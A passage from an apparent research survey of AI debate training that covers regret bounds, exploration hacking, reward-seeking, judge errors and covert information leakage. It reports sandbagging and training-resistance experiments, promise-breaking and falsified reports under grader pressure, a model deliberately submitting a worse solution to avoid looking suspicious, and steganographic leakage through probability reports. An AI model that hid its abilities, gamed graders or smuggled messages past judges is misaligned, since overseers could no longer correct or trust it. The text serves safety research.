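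This is the best reason for optimism about debate training, but it comes from only five games, four of which resemble each other. The games are also small enough that a computer can calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent would win in about a minute. Nobody can do this calculation for two language models, so developers could not confirm that debate training had worked equally well.

### Games with too many strategies to list

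Standard no-regret methods keep a probability for every strategy and update all the probabilities each round. A debater whose strategies are all possible 1,000-bit messages has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, too many to update this way. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by assuming an oracle that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far.

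An exact oracle is not enough, because a player who always makes the best reply to the past is predictable. In matching pennies, an opponent could beat such a player every time. More generally, an efficient algorithm with only this oracle cannot guarantee total regret below order √N, where N is the number of strategies. Chen and colleagues therefore assume a "smooth" oracle, which adds random noise to each strategy's total score before picking the highest. With one call per round, total regret over T rounds is at most of order √(T ln N). The bound depends on N only through its logarithm, so doubling the length of the messages doubles the number of rounds needed for a given average regret.

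Chen and colleagues' own algorithm also limits internal regret, which is how much a player could have gained by playing some other strategy every time they played a particular one. Low internal regret leads to a stronger equilibrium in games that are not zero-sum. The algorithm's regret bound is also on the order of √(T ln N), but it needs more than T oracle calls in each round.

The bounds still require a lot of training. The drug example in prover-estimator debate had a tolerance of 0.000625. Reaching it takes about 7 billion rounds, ignoring constants, if each strategy is a 1,000-bit message. But in the debate theorems a strategy is a whole policy, and if the strategies are all the settings of a network with a billion 16-bit weights, the same formula gives about 10¹⁷ rounds. These are worst-case figures, and real learners can exploit patterns that the formula ignores. But the analysis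 also counts each call to the oracle that finds a best reply as a single step, when in practice finding one means training a model.

*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) exploits one such pattern. It assumes that only *r* of the N strategies are good, and that each of these beats all the remaining strategies, whatever the opponent does. With the same smooth oracle, its algorithm starts from a small set of strategies and adds best replies to it. Each best reply must be one of the good strategies, so the set never grows beyond *r*. The algorithm keeps ordinary regret at the order of √(T log N). It also keeps swap regret, which allows a different replacement for each strategy, at the order of √(T*r*³ log *r*), with no dependence on N.

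This adds little for zero-sum debate, because low ordinary regret already brings average play to an equilibrium. The result is more useful for games where the players' interests partly coincide. The assumption also fits the difference between sense and nonsense better than the difference between truth and lies, because a grammatical argument does better than gibberish against any opponent, but a lie may do better than the truth whenever Bob fails to refute it. Buzaglo and colleagues have not yet tested the algorithm on language models.

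### Learning what the judge accepts

Both models give the debaters oracle access to a fixed table of payoffs and assume that the answer at equilibrium is correct. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that this skips the learning problem. In training, debaters have to learn from verdicts what the judge will accept, whereas theorists usually analyse the game as if the debaters already knew.

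They model training as a series of rounds:

1. A question arrives, and Alice proposes an answer, yes or no.
2. Alice and Bob exchange a fixed number of arguments.
3. The judge applies a standard to the question and the arguments and gives a verdict, yes or no, which both debaters see.
4. Alice has made a mistake if her answer differs from the true one, but nobody tells her.

The debaters know a class of possible standards but not which one the judge uses. The true answer is the one Alice can defend against every possible reply under the judge's actual standard. If Alice gives a wrong answer and the judge rules in her favor, the feedback doesn't reveal the mistake.

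Alice loses a round if the verdict contradicts her answer, and otherwise Bob loses. Some of Bob's losses are unavoidable, because Alice gave the right answer with arguments that no reply could defeat. Bob's regret is the number of his other losses. Alice could have avoided all her losses if she had known the standard, so her regret is simply how often she lost. This gives a bound:

mistakes ≤ Alice's regret + Bob's regret

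Suppose that Alice loses 30 of 1,000 rounds and Bob loses 970, and that 950 of Bob's losses were unavoidable because Alice's answers were right. Only the other 50 rounds can contain mistakes, and 50 is the sum of Alice's regret of 30 and Bob's of 20. Trainers can't calculate this bound for a real debate because they would need to know which of Bob's losses were unavoidable.

Lechner and colleagues also consider debaters who cooperate to find the true answers. Here they can say exactly how many mistakes are necessary, using a number they call the debate learning dimension. For a class of standards V and debates of length *n*, it is:

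DLdim(V, n) = sup_T min_q max_h m(h, q)

T is an adversary's plan, which sets the next question and verdict after every possible move by the debaters. In one run *q* through the plan, *h* is any set of true answers that still fits the verdicts, and m(*h*, *q*) is the number of mistakes the debaters have made if *h* is correct. So the dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force. Debaters who follow a deterministic method can guarantee a finite limit on their mistakes only if the dimension is finite, and the lowest limit they can guarantee equals the dimension.

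For example, suppose the same question comes up every round. Either the answer is yes and one particular document out of 40 will convince the judge, or the answer is no and none will. Each of the two debaters can show one document per round, so checking all 40 takes 20 rounds. If every verdict so far has been "no", both answers are still possible. Debaters who alternate between yes and no make at most 10 mistakes in those 20 rounds, and no deterministic method can guarantee fewer, so the dimension is 10. Because the debaters never see their mistakes, they have to track how many they would have made under each possible answer.

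### When opposed debaters fail to learn

Lechner and colleagues give an example where the debaters' objective determines whether they learn. There is again a single yes-or-no question, and Alice has two possible arguments. One is decisive, so the judge gives the right verdict whatever Bob says. The other is weak, and if Alice uses it, the judge agrees with whatever Bob says. Alice doesn't know the right answer or which argument is decisive. She starts with a random combination of answer and argument, keeps it as long as she wins, and switches to an untried one when she loses.

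| Alice's answer and argument | If Bob always agrees with her | If Bob always disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, decisive argument | Alice wins | Alice wins |
| Right answer, weak argument | Alice wins | Alice loses |
| Wrong answer, decisive argument | Alice loses | Alice loses |
| Wrong answer, weak argument | Alice wins | Alice loses |

Suppose Bob wants to minimise his worst-case losses. In the worst case, Alice always gives the right answer with the decisive argument, and Bob loses every round whatever he does. By this measure all his strategies are equally good, including always agreeing. But if he always agrees, Alice has a one in four chance of starting with a wrong answer and a weak argument, and then she wins every round and never changes. She can also arrive at this combination after losing once, so the expected share of wrong answers is about a third.

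If Bob instead minimises his worst-case regret, he always disagrees. Alice then loses with every combination except the right answer with the decisive argument. On average, she tries 1.5 losing combinations before she finds it. Two of the three losing combinations contain a wrong answer, so she gives one wrong answer on average, however long training lasts.

This is a good argument against judging debaters by their worst-case losses, but debate training usually rewards Bob for winning against the Alice he actually faces. Whenever she uses the weak argument, he wins by disagreeing and loses by agreeing, so ordinary training would push him to disagree. Subtracting the losses that no reply could have prevented would not change which reply is best in a given round.

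Lechner and colleagues' next example shows that minimising worst-case regret can also fail. Most of its questions are routine. Everyone knows the answer to these is no, but for each new one Alice has to guess which of two arguments will survive Bob's reply. Nothing can guarantee that she loses fewer than half of these rounds on average. There is also one special question. Alice doesn't know its answer, but the verdict on it is right whatever the debaters say.

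An Alice who ignores past verdicts and answers the special question at random each time also has a worst-case regret of half the number of rounds, so she counts as optimal. If the special question comes up every time, she is wrong in half the rounds. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because they learn the answer from the first verdict.

Lechner and colleagues conclude that learning can be impossible for adversarial debaters in cases where cooperating ones succeed. Their proof shows only that some adversarial debaters who meet the worst-case standard fail to learn. If an adversarial Alice remembered the first verdict, she would have the same worst-case regret and make at most one mistake. Gradient training, which rewards her for every win, would normally teach her to use that verdict.

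A broader and more serious objection is that the theorems about equilibria don't bound how many debates it takes to learn a judge's standard, and a wrong answer that wins looks exactly like a right one. Language models start with an advantage because they have already learned a great deal about human judgement from text. That should help more on familiar subjects than on new research questions, where people most need help.

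Cooperation also doesn't seem like a safe replacement for opposition. The results for cooperating debaters assume that they share the goal of finding the true answer, and debate is supposed to work without that assumption. Two models that shared a different goal could cooperate to mislead the judge.

### What each kind of guarantee asks of training

Prover-estimator debate has a Stackelberg guarantee, so Alice's reward is informative only if Bob's strategy is close to the best reply to hers. While he is still learning, training can make Alice lie more. In the toy debate without a fine, suppose Alice starts out wrong 10% of the time, Bob starts out never checking, and both follow their gradients at the same speed. Lying earns Alice more reward than honesty until Bob checks a quarter of the time, so her error rate rises to 27% before falling to zero. If Bob learns five times as fast as Alice,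 her error rate peaks at 15%.

A real Bob has to find replies to new arguments as well as adjust how often he checks. Training him almost to his best after each change to Alice would take a lot of compute because, as Rudolph and colleagues point out, methods of this kind have to solve an entire reinforcement learning problem at every step. Developers could save time by starting from the previous Bob, but they would then need some other evidence that he is close to his best against the new Alice.

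A dominant-strategy guarantee avoids this problem. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, a fixed program can play Bob, so Alice faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Her training cannot cycle with an opponent's, and the exponential lower bound for two players does not apply. Li and colleagues claim that such training is more stable. They cite no experiments for this, but the difference between one-player and two-player optimisation is a good theoretical reason to expect it.

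Even so, a single learner can get stuck at a stationary point. Suppose Alice has learned to defend wrong answers with arguments that usually escape Bob's spot checks. A completely honest argument might earn her more, but only if she broke down the question and answered every subclaim correctly. If she gets only part of this right, she may earn less than she does by lying, so small changes to her strategy would not lead her to honesty. She would have to try the completely honest strategy often enough for training to reinforce it.

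## What if the model holds back during training?

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model tries, so a model that understands its training could avoid behaviour that it does not want reinforced. This is called exploration hacking, and it could prevent the debaters from reaching the equilibrium that the theorems assume. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) applies the term only if the model has the ability that it isn't showing. One sign would be that it uses the ability when the prompt is slightly different.

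### A counterargument that Bob never uses

Suppose Alice is defending a false claim. Bob usually questions her sources, which wins him 20% of these debates, but he also knows a sound counterargument that would win all of them. If he tries it in 1% of debates, he wins with it about 100 times in a run of 10,000, and training makes him use it more often. If he tries it once in a billion debates, even a run of 10 million has only a 1% chance of including it. If he never tries it, the judge can't reward it, so training doesn't strengthen it.

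Alice therefore keeps lying and winning 80% of the time. Neither debater tries anything that works better, so their rewards level off and training looks finished. They have reached a stable point, but it isn't an equilibrium, because Bob could win every debate by switching to the counterargument.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for this effect. It predicts that each batch of training changes a behaviour's frequency in proportion to its current frequency multiplied by its advantage under the reward. The formula predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards, using one constant fitted to a single run and measurements taken only before reinforcement learning began. Bob's counterargument has a large advantage but a frequency of zero, so the formula predicts no change.

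Bob might avoid the counterargument because he doesn't want people to know about it, as in Buhl and colleagues' example, or because he and Alice share some aim outside the game. The rewards would be the same if he had never thought of it, which would be an ordinary failure to converge.

### Exploration guarantees

An exploration guarantee is evidence that a model is not passing up substantial reward by leaving strategies untried. For Bob, it would have to establish that

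max over B′ of u(A, B′) − u(A, B) ≤ α

Here A and B are the debaters' current policies, B′ is any other policy Bob could have, and u is Bob's average payoff. If this condition and the matching one for Alice both hold, play is by definition within α of an equilibrium.

Buhl and colleagues prefer this target to detecting scheming, where a model behaves well in training to protect a hidden goal. Scheming is hard to define because one must specify what counts as a model's goal and which behaviour serves it. The inequality avoids this problem because it contains only payoffs, and Bob passes up reward whether he is scheming or merely stuck.

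A model can also avoid some behaviour without losing reward. Jang and colleagues describe a model that scores well in training, but only in ways that fit its own preferences. An exploration guarantee would not detect this. But in a game where every approximate equilibrium is honest, such a model would still have to answer almost all questions correctly, so the theorem would hold.

The guarantee is hard to obtain because the maximum covers every policy Bob could have, and nobody can search them all. Finding a better reply would prove that Bob was falling short, but he might still be falling short if the search found none. The tolerance is also tiny. In the drug example from prover-estimator debate it was 0.000625, and measuring one policy's average payoff that precisely could take about 2.6 million debates. If the counterargument matters in only one debate in 10,000, and using it raises Bob's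 payoff there from −1 to 1, avoiding it lowers his average payoff by 0.0002. That is within the tolerance, so he could always avoid the counterargument and still satisfy the guarantee.

Buhl and colleagues say they do not know how to get robust exploration guarantees. They call it "mostly a hunch" that exploration hacking is the main thing that could keep training from reaching the right equilibrium. In a comment on UK AISI's alignment agenda, a member of the team wrote that the exercise had made exploration hacking seem a larger part of the problem, which was encouraging because exploration hacking might be tractable.

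### How someone might obtain one

The most direct check is to have a trusted model, one the developers are confident isn't holding back, write each reply many times and keep the best version. A model that finds the counterargument in 1% of attempts has about a 95% chance of finding it at least once in 300. If the trusted model's best replies beat Alice far more often than a stronger, fully trained Bob does, something is wrong with Bob. This sets a minimum standard for him, but it can't show whether he is holding back strategies that the trusted model cannot find at all.

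Developers could also freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, Buhl and colleagues would count that as evidence that she was not exploration hacking. The test seems to measure Bob more directly than Alice, because it checks whether he had a better reply available. But if Bob is the one holding back, he can keep avoiding the counterargument during the extra training. Starting with a different model as Bob would make the test much more convincing.

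Another proposal is to train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. This predictor could save a lot of computation, but it would have to learn from cases where exploration did increase the reward, and it may be least reliable for strategies unlike any it has seen. Buhl and colleagues also suggest searching for contexts in which the model answers differently. If Bob uses the counterargument in an ordinary conversation but never in training, that shows he is able to produce it.

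Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that developers will need new methods that examine a model's internals. One idea is to build a formal explanation of the network's behaviour that is less strict than a proof. Developers would use it to predict whether training levelled off because the debaters reached equilibrium or because they stopped exploring. Such an explanation could in principle cover strategies that nobody has sampled, which the behavioural tests cannot.

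A related idea uses singular learning theory, which studies how the geometry around a network's trained weights relates to what it has learned. Researchers hope to find additional training data that would have an unusually large effect on reward, which would suggest that the model had been avoiding something. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning. It predicts that training moves in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, so a policy can look settled when it has only reached an early stage. An experiment in a small grid world matched this prediction, but a grid world is very different from a language model that deliberately hides a strategy.

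Finally, researchers can build models that hold back on purpose and test which countermeasures work on them. Only this proposal has substantial results on language models so far.

### Can language models resist training?

Jang and colleagues fine-tuned models with 14 billion parameters to underperform on particular tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to recover the lost performance. On coding problems, the original model passed about 65% of tests. The fine-tuned model still did so in ordinary contexts, but passed only about 20% when given a cue associated with safety testing. When the model had been fine-tuned enough, reinforcement learning left that 20% almost unchanged. Models with less fine-tuning recovered to two or three times their initial score.

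On a biology test with a search tool, training rewarded accuracy, but the altered model got worse in the contexts where it was meant to hold back and improved elsewhere. Instructions alone were much less effective than fine-tuning. On a task about writing efficient code for graphics chips, a model that had only been told to underperform recovered within 100 training steps, while a fine-tuned one kept underperforming for more than 500.

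These experiments show that a model can selectively resist reinforcement learning. They don't show that a model would learn to do so by itself, since the researchers trained the behaviour in and tested only one family of models and one training algorithm.

The countermeasures worked well. A separate model that saw only the final answers could reliably tell the altered models from ones that were simply weak. Adding a little random noise to the altered models' weights temporarily improved their scores, which exposed the hidden ability. Training on examples of good answers restored coding performance within about 100 steps, even though the examples came from a smaller model. This kind of training doesn't depend on what the model chooses to try. In debate, a weaker trusted model could supply counterarguments in the same way, but only ones it can find itself.

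Jang and colleagues also found that training was harder for models to resist on tasks with finer-grained scores than on multiple-choice questions. This may favour prover-estimator debate, which has graded payoffs, over debates that end in a win or a loss.

To find out whether existing models would hold back without special training, researchers gave 12 leading models a virology test and planted files about the models' supposed training for them to discover. A judge model classified 23.3% of responses as exploration hacking when the files gave full information, 18.8% with partial information and 17.9% with minimal information. Each model had 20 trials per condition, so the last two figures differ by only two responses out of 240. Exploration hacking was rare when the researchers instead put minimal information directly in the instructions.

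Jang and colleagues conclude that current models do not do this spontaneously. Given the 17.9% result, reassurance seems premature, although the researchers had planted the information and no training took place. Many models reasoned about their training but did not act on it, so they seem to lack the inclination more than the ability. Developers have since released stronger models. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists models that withhold abilities during training among the problems for researchers to study.

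### Training also produces reward-seekers

Exploration hacking requires a model that will give up reward for something else. But there is also evidence that reinforcement learning pushes some models towards doing whatever they think earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They used invented documents to teach two copies of each version opposite beliefs. One copy was taught that its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other was taught the reverse.

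In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows the share of cases where the model broke the promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| **Early version** | 40% | 24% |
| **Late version** | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it read any documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader wanted honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

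Højmark and colleagues also taught the models conflicting beliefs about harmless coding style choices. Averaged over 14 evaluations, four successive versions sided more and more with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Preferences among those other authorities changed much less. The trend toward the grader was clear on some evaluations and mixed on others.

The effect also doesn't seem to be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a course project on one model, but it is a good reason not to treat reward-seeking as an inevitable result of training.

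*Physics of RL* proposes that variety in training tasks favors general habits over tricks that work on only one task. Suppose a batch contains 100,000 attempts, spread evenly over 100 tasks. If the model uses a one-task trick in 10% of its attempts at that task, the trick appears 100 times. Reward-seeking, the general habit of working out what the grader will reward, also appears 100 times if the model uses it in 0.1% of all attempts. The habit can start out 100 times rarer than the trick and still receive as much reinforcement. In the post's toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking prevail even when it starts very rare.

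Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring such pressures and tests it on several training set-ups. The framework aims to identify which parts of training make a trait more common. It could eventually help with exploration guarantees by showing whether training is pushing a debater towards seeking reward or away from it.

### What this means for debate

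A Bob who cares only about the reward for his current debate has no reason to hide a winning counterargument, so he is much closer to the player in the theorems than a Bob who is trying to protect his values from training. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, uses "fitness-seekers" for a wider class of AIs that want to do well by the standards training selects for. Its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* judges them more likely than schemers and easier to defend against. Its *Fitness-Seekers* suggests they may be more likely partly because a schemer also has to check whether seeking reward still serves its long-term goal, and that reasoning may fade away if it never changes what the schemer does in training.

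But a model can also seek reward to protect another aim, for instance by scoring well so that developers don't modify it. The tests by Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish this kind of model from one that wants reward for its own sake. The first kind might try to win almost every debate and hold back only where winning would expose something it wants to hide. So evidence of reward-seeking makes exploration hacking less likely, but it can't replace an exploration guarantee.

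Developers also cannot rely on models to reveal such motives in their written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. They also describe a case in which Claude Mythos obtained a task's correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

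Even a debater that fully pursues reward will be honest only to the extent that the judge rewards honesty. Bob will look for sound counterarguments if the judge rewards them, but if a misleading objection also fools the judge, Bob will look for that too, and better exploration will help him find it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, warn that with an imperfect grader, a model can pursue "what looks correct over what is correct".

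## What if the judge is wrong, or true answers still do harm?

A debater that pursues reward perfectly gives whatever answers result from combining the judge's small decisions. Buhl and colleagues define this precisely using an ideal process that nobody could run in practice. Every possible argument and counterargument is written out, and a human judge, or a model simulating one, decides every detail those arguments rest on. In the drug example, the judge would decide all 125 details instead of one.

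The debate theorems show that near equilibrium, a trained system's answers match what this process would produce, apart from small errors. They do not show that the process finds the truth, which Buhl and colleagues treat as a hypothesis that needs its own evidence. The stability condition is meant to deal with the small errors. That leaves open whether step-by-step argument leads to the truth at all, and whether the judge is right about the details.

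### Where a complete argument goes wrong

People know some things only from experience. When Barnes and colleagues were choosing physics puzzles for their debates, they tried one about the odd behaviour of slinkies. Videos showed what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a compelling explanation of why. The team dropped such questions because it did not expect debate to work when a debater's only argument is that it has seen the thing happen.

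A judge who could watch the video would have the answer, but no equivalent recording exists for judgments of research taste. An experienced researcher may correctly sense that a project will fail, drawing on hundreds of half-remembered projects, without being able to break that sense into claims a stranger could check. Buhl and colleagues say this problem might be especially likely in AI research. The ideal process would miss such truths, so any debate that copies it faithfully would miss them too.

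It is worse if the process accepts something false. Suppose Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She says three lie between 0 and 5, and two lie between 5 and 10. When asked about each claim, she lists 2, 3 and 5 for the first and 5 and 7 for the second. Each claim is true if "between" includes 5, but the total counts 5 twice. Judging every detail does not help, because each judge sees only one detail and nobody compares the definitions.

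Cross-examination catches this because it makes Alice settle on one meaning of "between". Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that prover-estimator debate lacks this protection, and they hope a later protocol will combine the two.

A debater can also mislead with claims that are all true and unambiguous. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often broke a problem down incorrectly, so that true subclaims led to a false conclusion. Li and colleagues guard against this with a combining rule that can reject any breakdown people cannot easily verify, though it may also reject some correct arguments.

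### Random errors and shared ones

Suppose the judge gets 20% of details wrong at random. A debater then wins 80% of the time if their last claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Debaters still win more often by telling the truth, although training needs more debates to pick up the weaker signal. Asking five such judges and taking the majority would cut the error rate to about 6%.

None of this works if the judges' errors are correlated. If all five judges wrongly accept the same kind of claim, a majority vote won't correct the error, and training teaches the debaters to end on that kind of claim.

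Prover-estimator debate has a particular weakness here, because the prover can word subclaims to exploit a judge's biases. Suppose judges tend to accept cheerfully worded claims and reject claims that mention harm. Bob, the estimator, puts the probability that a drug is safe at 50%. Alice, the prover, says this is too low and splits the claim into cheerful subclaims, such as "most patients tolerate the drug well". If Bob predicts the judge correctly and gives these high probabilities, they contradict his 50% and he loses the consistency check. If he gives them lower probabilities to match his 50%, the judge contradicts him at the end, when the stake is higher. If he had started at 90%, Alice could have said that was too high and split the claim into subclaims like "few patients suffer side effects", which the judge would reject.

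Bob has no good reply because the judge's answers imply both that the drug is safe and that it isn't. The theorems exclude this case by assuming that correct answers to the subclaims give the correct answer to the main claim, however Alice splits it.

Developers could look for such biases by running trial debates in mathematics, where they can compare verdicts with known answers. But judges who do well in mathematics may do badly in other fields, where developers can check only for the biases they already know about. A model that stands in for the judge adds a second source of error, and it might deliberately misrepresent human judgement to help the debater. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of their safety case. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in this kind of oversight.

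The problem is probably worst in safety research, where UK AISI's team would most like to use debate. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this research consists of tasks with no clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. AIs doing this research could therefore produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments" without intending to deceive. A post about the paper, with the same title, adds that debate has no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence.

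### Allowing for errors in unknown places

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests building some of these errors into the rules. The proposal assumes that the judge H is wrong on only a small share of questions, but that nobody knows which:

Pr[H(x) is wrong] ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from a distribution μ

Here ε is the judge's error rate, not the trained system's. Bob may pick any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the distribution and change the judge's answers to them however he likes. He will make the changes that hurt Alice most. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win at equilibrium only if her argument survives every change Bob is allowed to make. One of those changes is to correct all the judge's actual errors, so an argument that survives every allowed change would also survive that correction.

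Suppose the distribution consists of 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 0.1%, so Bob can change ten of the judge's answers. Alice's claim needs a majority of 99 papers, and the judge decides whether to accept each paper by answering one question. If the judge would accept 66 papers, Bob can only reduce that to 56, and Alice wins. If the judge would accept 55, Bob needs to change only six answers, and Alice loses. She could not defend the opposite conclusion either, so the protocol could report that the question is too close for this judge to settle.

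The result depends heavily on the distribution of questions. If the distribution covered a million questions on every subject, the same 0.1% would let Bob change 1,000 answers, including all 99 about these papers, and even complete agreement among the papers would not protect Alice. Wei Dai raised this objection in the comments, using questions about whether computer programs ever halt. Questions about any one program make up so little of the distribution that Bob could change every answer relevant to it.

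The judge may also err far more often in debates than on ordinary questions. Suppose a human judge misjudges only claims about one obscure statistical test, and these claims make up one in 1,000 of the questions the judge normally gets. Trained debaters who discover this might end half their debates on such claims. The judge would then be wrong on 0.1% of ordinary questions and 50% of the questions that decide debates.

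Irving points out that trainers can always see which questions the debaters end on. The trainers could therefore measure errors on those questions instead, but the measurement would go out of date as the debaters learned new tactics.

Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when most of the questions have no answer key. Irving offered two partial solutions. Developers could pay for better answers to a sample of questions, for instance from teams of experts with more time, and compare them with the system's answers. They could also raise ε until the system stops being useful, then lower it a little. Irving concedes that this second method, which would set a safety parameter based on usefulness, "isn't amazing".

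Bob's list of changed answers could also be far too long to write down. Irving's remedy, which borrows from cross-examination, is for the trainers to save a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and ask Cliff about each question as it comes up. They reset Cliff every time, and they test him on random questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many. But before the debate begins, Cliff has to know what he would reject anywhere in the tree, which could be very hard. Irving is also unsure how much of the result would hold for debaters with limited computing power.

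### Learning from a judge who errs

Irving's proposal concerns what happens at equilibrium, but wrong verdicts can also stop debaters from learning which answers are right. Lechner and colleagues studied this by adding k misjudged rounds to their model, in which debaters learn a judge's standard from verdicts.

In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct answer after every round. If k of these answers are wrong, a good learner makes at most about k mistakes, plus lower-order terms:

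k + O(√(kL) + L)

L is the Littlestone dimension, which measures how hard the task is to learn. If 1% of the answers are wrong, the learner's error rate falls towards 1% as the run gets longer.

Debate can be much worse. For every value d of the debate learning dimension, Lechner and colleagues construct a class of standards on which every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, so wrong verdicts multiply the difficulty of the task rather than adding to it.

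The earlier example, where the debaters search 40 documents for one that would prove the answer is yes, illustrates why. With a reliable judge, the search takes 20 rounds and leads to at most 10 mistakes. If the judge may err in k rounds, a "no" to the right document could be one of the errors, so the debaters have to show every document k + 1 times before they can be sure that none is convincing. That takes 20(k + 1) rounds, and they may answer wrongly in half of them. With one possible error, the limit rises from 10 mistakes to 20, and with nine it rises to 100.

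Another example shows how a judge's errors can hide the answer completely. The answers to the questions are either all yes or all no, and each debate can go four ways. Three lead to the right verdict and one to the wrong verdict, but the debaters can't tell which is which. With a reliable judge, they can argue at random and follow the majority of verdicts, making fewer than nine mistakes on average however many rounds they play. But if the verdict is wrong in a third of the first 300 rounds whatever they argue, the chance of a right verdict in any of those 300 rounds is 2/3 × 3/4, or one half. The debaters then can't learn anything from the verdicts and can only guess, so the 100 misjudged rounds lead to about 150 mistakes.

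Lechner and colleagues also found that cooperating debaters who use a randomised method based on majority voting make at most 16kd mistakes on average. So k × d is the right rate of growth, but the constant is too large for the bound to be reassuring. With 100 misjudged rounds out of 10,000 and a dimension of 10, the bound is 16,000 mistakes, which is more than the number of rounds.

These are worst cases, and nobody knows the dimension of a real judge's standard. Still, a systematic bias keeps producing wrong verdicts throughout training, so k grows with the length of the run. In the worst cases, longer training would not bring the debaters' error rate down to the judge's.

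### True answers that serve another aim

Even with a perfect judge, a model could choose among acceptable answers, since many programs can pass the same tests and many pieces of research advice are sound. A model with its own aim could always pick the acceptable answer that suits it, such as code with a hidden weakness, or good advice that never mentions a flaw in the user's experiment. Debate can catch some of this if a person would recognise the flaw once Bob pointed it out. It helps less when the flaw is too subtle to explain, or when each answer is harmless alone but the pattern across many does damage.

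Pfau and Irving proposed a game to prevent this in *Unexploitable search* (2025). It makes the model's choices unpredictable:

1. Bob secretly picks a rule that labels some outputs bad.
2. Alice produces an output.
3. If Bob's rule doesn't label it bad, Alice wins.
4. If the rule does label it bad, Bob wins if he can produce a similar output that scores as well and that his rule accepts.

Suppose eight programs do a job equally well. Four have a security hole, and each of these has a nearly identical version without the hole. If Alice always submits the same program, Bob labels it bad, offers its counterpart and wins. At equilibrium, she submits all eight equally often and he picks one at random to label bad, so he wins one time in eight. Half the programs she submits then have no security hole, even though Bob never had to know what one looks like.

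The game is meant for settings where harm requires many coordinated choices. If Alice's plan needs a hole in each of 20 separate programs, and each program is equally likely to be safe or unsafe at random, the plan has about a one in a million chance. A model that writes unsafe code half the time would still be terrible where one hole could cause a disaster.

The one-half figure also requires each flawed program to have its own clean twin. If one clean program had five flawed versions, each with a different hole, every flawed version would still have a clean program nearby, but a random choice would be clean only one time in six.

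A commenter objected that the game could make a well-behaved Alice worse. In the example with eight programs, an Alice who chose only among the four clean ones would lose one time in four, so the game would reward her for adding the flawed ones. The reply was that harmless outputs normally far outnumber harmful ones, so an honest Alice would already vary her outputs enough. That is plausible for most requests, but the guarantee is lost when flawed solutions are common.

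If training simply rewards randomness, a model can earn the reward by varying the names of its variables. Pfau and Irving suggest limiting Bob to rules that a short prompt can describe, which would exclude most such trivial differences. The commenter preferred to penalise outputs that a human would be unlikely to write. This directly discourages strange choices, but it needs a steady supply of human work and tends to limit the system to human ability. Pfau and Irving had not tested their game. They would find it convincing if a model trained to write vulnerable code returned to the normal rate of vulnerabilities after playing it.

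### What an honest transcript can give away

A debater has even more freedom in choosing arguments than in choosing an answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater proves that it is, but picks evidence that also hints that the owners neglected maintenance. Nobody asked about that, and the judge may not notice the hint. In other debates, the hidden fact could be private, such as a patient's diagnosis.

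A debater can disclose information without any bad intent. Suppose the task is to find any one faulty part in a machine with two halves, and a careless worker assembled one half, which contains three-quarters of the faulty parts. A debater that searches at random and reports the first fault it finds answers correctly, but also gives the reader a 75% chance of guessing which half the careless worker assembled.

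The paper measures deliberate disclosure in the version of doubly-efficient debate where Alice states a probability at every step. The judge tolerates small errors in these probabilities, and Alice can hide a message in them. The hidden fact is a number Q, equal to 1 or −1. Alice estimates each probability honestly and then adds ΔQ, so all her reports are slightly too high if Q is 1 and slightly too low if it is −1. If Δ is below 1/(16*d*), where *d* is now a precision setting of at least 150, this changes her chance of winning by at most about 1.5 percentage points.

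Over T rounds, the information she reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the reader knows Q. When *d* is 150, the largest shift this theorem covers is 1/2400. In a debate of 5.76 million steps, each with an honest probability near one half, that shift raises or lowers the expected number of "yes" results by 2,400, while chance typically moves the total by about 1,200. A reader who knew the honest probabilities could work out Q with about 98% accuracy.

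The debater in this result needs millions of steps to leak a single yes-or-no fact, which is not alarming for short debates. But this debater can only nudge probabilities. A debater that argues in ordinary language also chooses its words, its examples and the order of its points, and could probably reveal far more in far less space.

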